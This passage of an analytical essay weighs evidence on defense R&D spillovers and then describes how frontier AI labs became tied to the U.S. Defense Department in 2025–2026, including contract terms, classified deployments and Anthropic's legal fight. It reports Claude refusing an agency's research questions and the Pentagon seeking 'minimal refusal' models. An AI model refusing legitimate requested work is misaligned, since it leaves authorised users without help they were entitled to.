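ε = (ΔP/P) ÷ (ΔG/G)

Suppose the government spends $50 million on research in an industry and companies spend $200 million of their own. The government then raises its spending by 10 percent, or $5 million.

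| Elasticity | Companies' own research afterward | Total research afterward | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $210 million | $265 million | Companies add $2 for each new government dollar |
| 0 | $200 million | $255 million | Companies do not react |
| −0.1 | $198 million | $253 million | Companies cut 40 cents for each new government dollar |
| −0.25 | $195 million | $250 million | Companies cut as much as the government adds |

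A positive elasticity means that government money leads companies to spend more of their own, which economists call crowding in. It does not prove that there was any spin-off, because the companies may have spent the extra money on weapons.

### Companies' own research

Early studies often found that companies with more federal research contracts also spent more of their own money on research. In the 1980s the economist Frank Lichtenberg pointed out that a company with excellent engineers would win more contracts and also spend more on its own research, even if the contracts had no effect on that spending. When he compared the same companies over time, most of the positive relationship disappeared.

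He later studied about 170 industrial companies from 1979 to 1984 and separated competitive government contracts from noncompetitive ones. Each dollar of competitive contracts led companies to spend roughly 50 cents more on their own research, apparently because they hoped to win the next design competition. Noncompetitive contracts tended to reduce companies' own research spending. The extra research may have done little for civilian customers, since a company trying to win a fighter contract would research fighter aircraft. The government might also repay part of the extra spending as overhead.

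More recent estimates are larger. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) used data on industries in many richer countries, beginning in the late 1980s, and on individual French firms. Governments may give research money to industries that are already doing well, so the paper used changes in funding predicted from a country's defense research. Military plans usually have little to do with a particular industry's prospects. The paper found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research, an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, and the additional private research raised productivity.

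This is the best evidence that defense money can attract company money, though most of the international data come from after the Cold War. The elasticity also measures spending, some of which may pay for the same research at a higher price. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used a government survey of households to study the pay of scientists and engineers. He found that federal research spending raised their wages considerably, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If a standard estimate credited a program with $130 million of additional research, the real figure would be between about $87 million and $100 million.

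Firms with no federal contracts also had to pay the higher wages, so Goolsbee's result is direct evidence of crowding out. Better pay should ease the shortage by drawing students into these fields, but a doctorate takes years, and a military buildup may end before they graduate.

Timing may explain much of the disagreement about companies' own research. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every major change in research appropriations since the Second World War at the Defense Department, NASA and three other federal agencies or their predecessors. They excluded changes that Congress might have made in response to the economy and tracked what happened in the 15 years after each remaining change. They measured research as a stock of capital, meaning past spending minus an allowance for what has become obsolete.

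In the December 2025 version of their paper, companies' own research capital rose after an increase in defense appropriations. After about five years, it had grown by as much as 85 cents for each dollar added to defense research capital. Later it fell below where it would otherwise have been, by as much as 88 cents per dollar. Whether defense spending appears to crowd company research in or out therefore depends on which years an economist measures.

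The later fall may have happened because defense research spending itself usually fell back after the initial increase, leading contractors to cut the research they had been doing to win military orders. It does not have to mean that defense work slowly drew resources away from civilian laboratories. Nondefense research capital also rose by up to 93 cents for each dollar of defense research capital, so it is hard to attribute the companies' response to defense money alone.

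### Wartime contracts and the space race

Some of the strongest evidence for lasting benefits comes from before the Cold War. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicine and many other military problems. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced all the inventions it funded and found that its contracts helped create clusters of technology companies around the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They think the clusters kept growing mainly because inventors and firms benefit from being near one another. Some of these places, notably the area around MIT, also received a great deal of Cold War defense money, so it is hard to separate the effect of the wartime contracts from that of the later funding.

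The contracts also permanently shifted American invention toward the fields the office had funded. This may have crowded out some work in other fields, if inventors left them for electronics. Gross's study of secrecy orders showed that the war could also hurt companies that had no contracts.

The space race was another urgent national project, but its wider economic effects seem to have been much smaller. NASA's share of the federal budget grew from 0.9 percent in 1961 to 4.4 percent in 1966, and its contractors employed 376,700 people at the peak. NASA is a civilian agency, but it bought much of its hardware from the aerospace firms that supplied the military, under similar contracts.

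In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied how this money affected manufacturing. NASA had looked for places that already had useful technology, and those places might have grown without the money. They therefore used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program to list the technologies a space program needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the industries in each county that had already worked on those technologies, and compared them with others over the period from 1947 to 1992.

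In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the materials it buys) grew by around 35 to 50 percent in the industries that benefited. But other industries in the same counties did not gain, nor did neighboring counties. The contractors grew without becoming much more productive. Each dollar of NASA spending added only about 30 cents of output. That figure is uncertain, since a 2023 version of the study put it at about $1.60, but neither version found that NASA's technology made other local firms more productive.

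Kantor thought that NASA had mostly combined and sped up existing ideas. This seems plausible, since the work was largely engineering and only 1.7 percent of the people working for NASA or its contractors in 1965 were at universities. But the wartime office also paid for urgent applied work, so urgency alone does not explain why its contracts and NASA's had such different effects. The office spread its money over many young fields, while NASA had one overriding goal. The researchers also measured different outcomes, and a cluster can produce many patents without a measurable rise in productivity.

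### Productivity in the whole economy

Fieldhouse and Mertens got a more favorable result for NASA. They measured total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital. An increase in nondefense appropriations large enough to raise government research capital by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. The gain was about the same when they counted only NASA's appropriations.

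Both results could be right. If a NASA contractor had found a better way to test electronics, and manufacturers in every county had adopted it and become 1 percent more productive, Kantor and Whalley would have found no effect, because they compared counties and industries with one another. The gain would have shown up in Fieldhouse and Mertens's national figures. Kantor and Whalley also left out services and the work at universities and NASA's own research centers. But in national figures, the effect of the spending is harder to separate from other events of the same years, and there was only one space race to study.

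Local figures can also exaggerate the national benefit. If an inventor moves from Ohio to California to work on rockets, California's gain is partly Ohio's loss. Kantor and Whalley found that inventors in space industries moved toward places with NASA work, but too few moved to change the study's results much.

For nondefense research as a whole, the productivity gain became clear after 8 to 15 years. Part of the gain may have come from additional schools and roads that states and cities built after the appropriations rose. Fieldhouse and Mertens removed this part and estimated that a 1 percent increase in nondefense research capital by itself raised output by about 0.06 percent. That capital averaged 3.9 percent of gross domestic product, so each additional dollar of it produced roughly $1.50 of additional output a year (0.06 divided by 0.039). Their own estimates ranged from $1.40 to $2.10.

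The study did not find a comparable benefit from defense research. In its main estimate, productivity rose between two and eight years after an increase in defense appropriations and then declined, though the decline was generally too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Estimates of the return on defense research varied widely with the method. These inconclusive results do not show that defense research was useless to civilians.

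Secrecy may be one reason for the difference, since a company cannot use a classified result. Defense money also paid for different work. As much as 66 cents of each additional defense dollar went to development, while up to 32 cents of each additional nondefense dollar went to basic research and another 20 cents to applied research. Knowing how to fit a radar into a particular bomber is useful to fewer people than knowing a new method for processing signals.

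Fifteen years may also be too short to capture defense spillovers. Dragon Systems, for example, released its dictation program 21 years after DARPA ended its first speech program. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge this possibility and cite Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who found that increases in military spending raised output and productivity in the long run, apparently because more of the government's spending then went to research.

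*Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2024) used companies' patents and accounts from 1950 to 2020 to estimate that a 1 percent fall in the public research from which a company could learn reduced its productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08 percent. The Defense Department and NASA provided most federal research money early in this period, so the result suggests that some of their work probably helped other companies. But the estimate combines defense and civilian research, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

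### The Air Force's open topics

Lichtenberg's comparison of competitive and noncompetitive contracts suggested that how the government buys research may matter as much as the amount it spends. The Air Force's awards to small businesses later provided a better test. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use.

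Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, compared the two types over the same period. Within each competition, they compared companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. Companies on either side of the cutoff should be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award.

Open awards led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt the winners' technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they helped the winners get more defense awards of the same kind. A small company could therefore become a regular supplier of research to the Air Force without producing anything that other customers wanted.

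Open competitions did better partly because they attracted newer companies with less history in the program. But Howell and colleagues found that openness also had its own effect. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that even conventional awards encouraged innovation when the Air Force had described the topic less specifically. This fits the history of the integrated circuit, which no military sponsor had specified.

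The study suggests that a military sponsor can produce more civilian benefit without giving up military benefit, at least while nobody knows which idea will work. It does not show that the Air Force should buy everything this way, because the awards were small and a service that needs a guidance unit for a particular missile has to specify it in some detail.

### Melman's depletion and Ruttan's six technologies

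Seymour Melman, the critic of "Pentagon capitalism", believed crowding out had damaged the whole economy. From *Our Depleted Society* (1965) onward, he argued that the military had taken so many engineers and so much capital that civilian industries could no longer keep their products and factories up to date. He often pointed to machine tools, where American manufacturers lost ground to foreign competitors. West Germany and Japan spent much less of their income on defense, and their manufacturing productivity grew faster.

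Goolsbee's wage figures support one step in this argument, because they show that defense money made scientists more expensive for everyone else. The comparison with West Germany and Japan is weaker, since both countries were rebuilding after the war and could adopt methods that American companies already used. The timing of the slowdown in American productivity also fits Melman's argument poorly. The slowdown began in the late 1960s, about when federal research spending started to shrink relative to the economy, mostly because of cuts at the Defense Department and NASA. If this spending had been the main thing holding civilian industry back, productivity should have grown faster afterward. Other things changed in those years too, so the slowdown does not prove that the cuts did harm.

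Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, argued nearly the opposite in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). He traced mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and space technology to military or defense-related support. He thought most of them would have developed much more slowly without it.

His histories include orders for finished parts, such as the circuits for Minuteman. Studies of research budgets largely miss these orders because most count as procurement, not research. An economist could therefore find little benefit from defense research even if defense orders had launched an industry.

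But Ruttan started with technologies that had succeeded, so he could not count the products that never appeared because the engineers who might have developed them were working on missiles. Military support can also affect which version of a technology civilians get. American power companies mostly adopted reactors related to the Navy's submarine reactors, which may not have been the best design for a power station. Even when civilians clearly benefit, the benefit may have little to do with what the military intended, as when an antitrust decree opened Bell's patents.

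Defense research did not generally displace an equal amount of company research in the short run, and some military programs clearly helped start civilian industries. But nobody has shown that defense research as a whole raised civilian productivity as much as nondefense research did, and the higher wages raised civilian employers' costs.

These findings come from comparing years, industries or places with more and less defense spending. No country is similar enough to stand in for a United States without the Cold War, so nobody can calculate what American engineers would have built in four decades of mostly civilian work. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates suggest that the economy would probably have gained more if Congress had spent the same money on civilian research, but Congress might not have spent it. It created NASA within a year of Sputnik because it feared the Soviet Union, and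 without that fear it might not have funded much of the civilian research that it did.

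## What ties AI laboratories to the defense establishment

Many Cold War contractors developed a technology with government money and then looked for civilian uses. The frontier AI laboratories, by contrast, built their models with private money and sold them commercially before the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025) became a serious customer. By late 2026, several laboratories had models on classified military networks, and OpenAI had promised to supply security-cleared engineers. Much more information is public about what the laboratories' contracts allow than about what the laboratories have done under them.

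### What a $200 million ceiling means

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The companies were to help develop "agentic" systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own, for combat, intelligence and office work.

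The $200 million was a ceiling, the most the government can spend under an agreement. The government commits money only when it obligates it, usually by placing an order, and pays as the company delivers. According to its June 2025 announcement, the department valued OpenAI's award at $200 million but obligated only $1,999,998 at signing, about 1 percent. It may have obligated far more since then, but the ceiling isn't evidence that it did.

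The gap between an agreement's ceiling and actual orders can be even larger in dollars. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon's New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) describes two Army agreements of up to ten years, one for as much as $10 billion with the software company Palantir and another for as much as $20 billion with the weapons maker Anduril. Anduril's president said of its agreement, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle." Palantir's two large recent orders, for $127 million and $48.1 million, add up to less than 2 percent of its ceiling. Such agreements do make later orders easier to place, as Palantir's did by replacing 75 separate contracts.

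The 2025 awards were small by military standards. Spending the full $800 million on the four laboratories over two years would take about 0.04 percent of the department's budget of nearly $1 trillion a year. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, called AI contracting a "sliver" of military spending, though a fast-growing one. The department's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other unmanned vehicles, so the figure is a poor guide to what the laboratories will earn.

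Unlike Lockheed's contract, OpenAI's award was also an "other transaction agreement" for a fixed amount. Congress exempted such agreements from most purchasing rules to attract companies that did not usually sell to the military. OpenAI therefore had less protection from cost overruns than a cost-plus contract would have given it, but it also faced much less oversight.

### Models and engineers on classified networks

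On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) lists them as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, the startup Reflection and SpaceX, which offers xAI's Grok models. The department did not say what it was paying any of them.

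The announcement made the change look larger than it was. An official said some of the companies had active contracts and others still had to sign one. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced two months earlier. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the new agreements changed much for them. Reflection had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot.

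OpenAI's agreement is the best documented. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it operates itself. The stack includes classifiers, programs that OpenAI can use to check whether the department is keeping to the agreed limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

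The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that an amended contract dated 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run military operations. The clause does not show where any engineer has worked.

At the end of August 2026 the department also added two models adapted for government users to GenAI.mil, its internal AI site, which already offered Google's Gemini. *ABD ordusunda yeni yapay zeka dönemi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for reading, drafting and planning logistics, and Grok for Government as a tool for strategic research and tracking supplies. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Grok analyzed munitions and targets quickly in military operations.

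For now, some military users seem to have less useful AI tools than commercial customers do. One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). GenAI.mil could not access the official's inbox or build agents. This is one anonymous opinion about an unclassified site, and the classified systems may be better.

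### Work with the Energy Department's laboratories

AI companies also have agreements with the Energy Department's national laboratories, nearly all of which are federally funded research centers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The plan was to move the machine to a classified network.

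Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees those three laboratories, on a classifier that separates suspicious questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in early tests and said in August 2025 that it had begun running the classifier on conversations with Claude, its chatbot. An agency with secret knowledge of weapons had thus changed how a commercial product handled its users' questions, in order to keep weapons knowledge from spreading, which Anthropic also wanted.

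The largest program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research on subjects from fusion energy to national security. In December the Energy Department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. These memorandums state an intention to work together but do not by themselves commit money or staff, so they are weaker evidence of a tie than Anthropic's classifier, which was already in use.

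The Defense Department also helps test AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions voluntary testing under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), the department's electronic intelligence agency, runs the testing.

### Influence on the research agenda

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 400 pages of contract records, and published its findings on 8 September 2026. The records show that the 2025 contracts covered much more than software access. The department could give all four companies test data for military uses and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, partly "to inform development / release of technologies". The contracts also anticipated "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis,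 cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

A laboratory that regularly tests its models on military problems could begin to train them to solve those problems. It might then assign its best people to the work, as some DARPA researchers had to do once the agency had promised the Army a self-driving vehicle. The contracts make this possible, but the companies are known only to have built prototypes and adapted models they already sold. The Intercept did not report that any of them had dropped a research project, or trained a general-purpose model differently, because of its contract. Such a shift would be hard to see from outside, because the companies do not publish their research budgets by subject, and there are no figures for them comparable to the federal data on DARPA's move from basic to applied work.

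The contracts also give the companies a say in the department's agenda. The companies agreed to comment on its AI strategy, take part in crisis simulations and forecast the risks of upcoming models. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and hold seminars on using it responsibly. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. She thought their forecasts had little evidence and emphasized risks, such as an arms race, that served the companies' interests. The Brennan Center for Justice similarly warns that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology they profit from.

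The department has a sensible reason to ask the companies for advice, since they know their next models better than anyone else does. It asked AT&T about the telephone network in 1981 for the same reason, and the technical parts of the resulting study came almost entirely from AT&T. The AI contracts require the companies to give advice, but they do not show that the department has followed any. People also move between the companies and the department. Broadband Breakfast reports that Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary. One appointment is weak evidence of influence either way, and someone who knows the department may be better at holding it to a contract.

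### What outsiders can learn

Secrecy has already limited what the public knows about the contracts. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its agreement and did not respond when asked for specific wording. The records that came out in September were heavily redacted. The government had blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment, so readers cannot compare it with the company's description of its safeguards. The released Google and xAI documents had no such section, but this is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet handed over Google's and xAI's classified-network contracts.

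Secrecy can also keep a company's own staff from knowing how the military uses their work. In the week of the May announcement, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's models in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. OpenAI's staff with security clearances may be able to learn more about how the military uses its models, but classification rules would limit what they could tell their colleagues.

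The effect on published research is only a possibility so far. A company that receives secret test data could not publish a paper that depended on that data. The Intercept described no such case, and one would be hard to distinguish from the secrecy that the laboratories already keep for commercial reasons.

### Lawful use and the companies' own limits

The companies had changed their rules on military work before the 2025 contracts. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance the next year. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that even during OpenAI's ban, the Defense Department used its models through Microsoft, whose service had different rules. Money from the 2025 contracts cannot have caused these changes, though the companies may have hoped for such contracts.

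In a January 2026 memorandum, according to LexBlog, the department said it wanted no limits on its use of AI beyond those in statutes and planned to write "any lawful use" into its contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Anthropic refused such terms, lost its defense work and was still contesting the result in court that autumn. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but also announced three limits it calls red lines. The contract language it has published is narrower than these limits.

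| Subject | OpenAI's public limit | Published contract language |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws |
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same rules |

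The surveillance language is the strongest, because OpenAI renegotiated it. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* objected that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the department after a public backlash. On 2 March OpenAI published an addition that extended the limits to tracking people with data bought from private companies. It also said that the NSA and other intelligence agencies in the department would need a new agreement to use its services. The word "intentionally" in the new language still leaves some room for surveillance that happens as a by-product of other work.

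The weapons limit depends on rules that the department partly writes. OpenAI says a later change to those rules could not loosen the limit, because its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published excerpt gives a date of January 2023 for the directive on testing autonomous weapons, but no date for the department policy on when a human must be in control, though the full contract might.

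OpenAI's technical safeguard is more convincing. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not permit. But officers could still use a model in the cloud to help them choose targets. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that U.S. Central Command had used Anthropic's models for this in Iran. None of OpenAI's three limits clearly forbids this use, as long as a person makes the decision.

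The department replies that the dangerous uses are already illegal or against its policy. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that the department "does not engage in any unlawful domestic surveillance" and has always believed in human oversight of weapons. This does not answer critics who worry about lawful surveillance.

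Other companies' terms may differ from OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that they had accepted the same terms, but Michael told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable". A person familiar with one agreement told Newsmax that it calls for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission.

A company's ability to enforce its terms also depends on how it delivers the model. Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, which are open, so a user can inspect and modify them. If the department runs one on its own computers, Nvidia cannot check how it is used in the way OpenAI says it can check the use of its own models, whatever the contract says. The department can also more easily do without a company that insists on a limit if it has several suppliers, and Michael told reporters in September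 that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

### The request for fewer refusals

The most disputed record concerns how often OpenAI's models should refuse a military request. OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to help plan an attack or select targets for a strike, which could make it useless for some of the work the department wants done. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), The Intercept's second article of 8 September, describes a version of the contract, numbered P00003, in which the department asked for special models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed on 6 February to a version with the same number.

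OpenAI denied ever accepting the clause. Its spokesman said the department had proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. The department also said the phrase was in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Defense Department needed more time to investigate.

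OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the signed contract, but it has not. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, though that does not affect the text of a government document. According to both the records and OpenAI's own statement, the department asked for fewer refusals, but neither establishes that OpenAI supplied a model trained to refuse less. The later contract still mentions models for particular missions, but the government redacted much of it.

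Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that refuses fewer legitimate requests, such as a bomb-disposal unit's question about explosives. OpenAI says it does not give the department models with the "guardrails off", but it controls the safety stack and could relax some checks for military users without removing them all. If OpenAI's account of the draft is right, it rejected a term the department wanted and still got the classified work three weeks later.

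## How far commercial revenue weakens the comparison

A company can reject a contract term more easily when it does not need the contract. Lockheed and RAND relied mainly on government money, but the frontier AI laboratories sell mostly to businesses and consumers. This difference is the main objection to comparing the laboratories with Cold War contractors, and Anthropic's accounts support it.

### Anthropic's dependence share

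Anthropic's defense agreement of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. If the Defense Department had paid all of it in a single year, the agreement's share of Anthropic's revenue would vary greatly with the period used to measure that revenue, because it has grown so fast.

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% |
| Annual rate stated in May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.4% |
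| Twelve months to 30 September 2026 | about $35 billion | 0.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8 billion | 0.3% |

The 2025 figure comes from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, an article on the company's initial public offering. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, takes the twelve-month figure from the prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion.

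The May figure is a run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Nobody audits run rates, and they overstate a company's revenue if its sales later fall. This one was about right at the time, since second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion comes to $46 billion over a year.

Government income is less certain than total revenue. The department may have paid only part of the $200 million ceiling, but that figure also leaves out other agencies and sales through contractors such as Palantir, whose Maven targeting system used Claude. Even ten times the ceiling would have been only about 6 percent of the past year's revenue. The government's share may not be so small at every laboratory. SpaceX, which offers xAI's Grok models, also launches military satellites and has much more government business to lose.

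### Other kinds of dependence

AT&T got a small share of its revenue from defense, but it still relied on the Defense Department's help to keep Western Electric in 1956. The table therefore also compares other features of each institution's position.

| Institution | Government share of revenue | Equipment | Other buyers | Secrecy | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System, 1950s and early 1960s | About 4% | Its own | Nearly everyone with a telephone | Secret weapons work, open transistor research | Very hard |
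| Lockheed, 1960s | 81% | Partly the government's | Few | Much secret work | Hard during a program |
| Early chip makers | Up to 100% of integrated-circuit sales | Mostly their own | Many within a few years | Little | Easier with a second source |
| RAND, 1950s | Nearly 100% | Its own building, the government's secret data | Almost none | Much secret work | Hard to do quickly |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Under 1% from the 2025 award | Mostly rented from cloud companies | Many businesses | Classified use until 2026, commercial secrets | Possible within months |

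Anthropic most resembles the chip makers after civilian customers had arrived. Unlike them, it rents most of its equipment, in the form of computing power. By 30 September it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. That is about 26 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, and it must pay much of the money whether or not it uses the computers. Amazon and Google are among both its largest suppliers and its largest shareholders. Anthropic thus depends on other technology companies for its equipment, whereas Lockheed depended on the government for much of its plant.

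These commitments make a fall in commercial sales dangerous, and the government can cause one even when it is not an important customer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. His prediction describes a kind of pressure that the share of a company's revenue coming from the government would not measure.

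### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the best test so far of what commercial revenue protects. Anthropic says it was the first frontier laboratory on the government's classified networks, where its models had been available since June 2024. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks collapsed.

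In February President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On 3 March Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Bloomberg reported the formal notice two days later (*Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The government had normally reserved this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

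The two sides also disagreed about how far the ban reached. Anthropic said in a statement that Hegseth had implied that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The company later argued that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of defense contracts. The ban's scope mattered much more to Anthropic than the $200 million. If the broader reading had prevailed, a manufacturer with one small Army order might have had to stop using Claude even in its civilian factories.

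Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under a defense procurement law that deals with sabotage by an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and she permanently barred enforcement.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had led to the designation.

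The evidence of risk was fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. But the majority only had to decide whether Hegseth's fear of a refusal during combat was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

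That ruling still stood on 20 November, so the department could keep ordering contractors to remove Claude from defense work. Anthropic had asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Defense Department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

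### What each side lost

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The increase from the second quarter to the third was 27 times the ceiling of the defense agreement. When the company's shares began trading on 19 November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion.

This shows that Anthropic could afford to lose the defense contract. The dispute may still have hurt the company, since revenue might have grown even faster without it. Anthropic told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the government's actions. It also warned that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reports. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but thezvi attributes this mainly to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models and to stronger competition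 from OpenAI.

Ownership also helps Anthropic resist. Since the listing, its seven co-founders have jointly controlled a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on key corporate matters. Shareholders who would give up the two limits for the government's business can't easily overrule the co-founders.

The Defense Department also managed without its supplier, though less smoothly. On 10 September Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that Michael also said soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Michael had an obvious reason to describe the change as a success.

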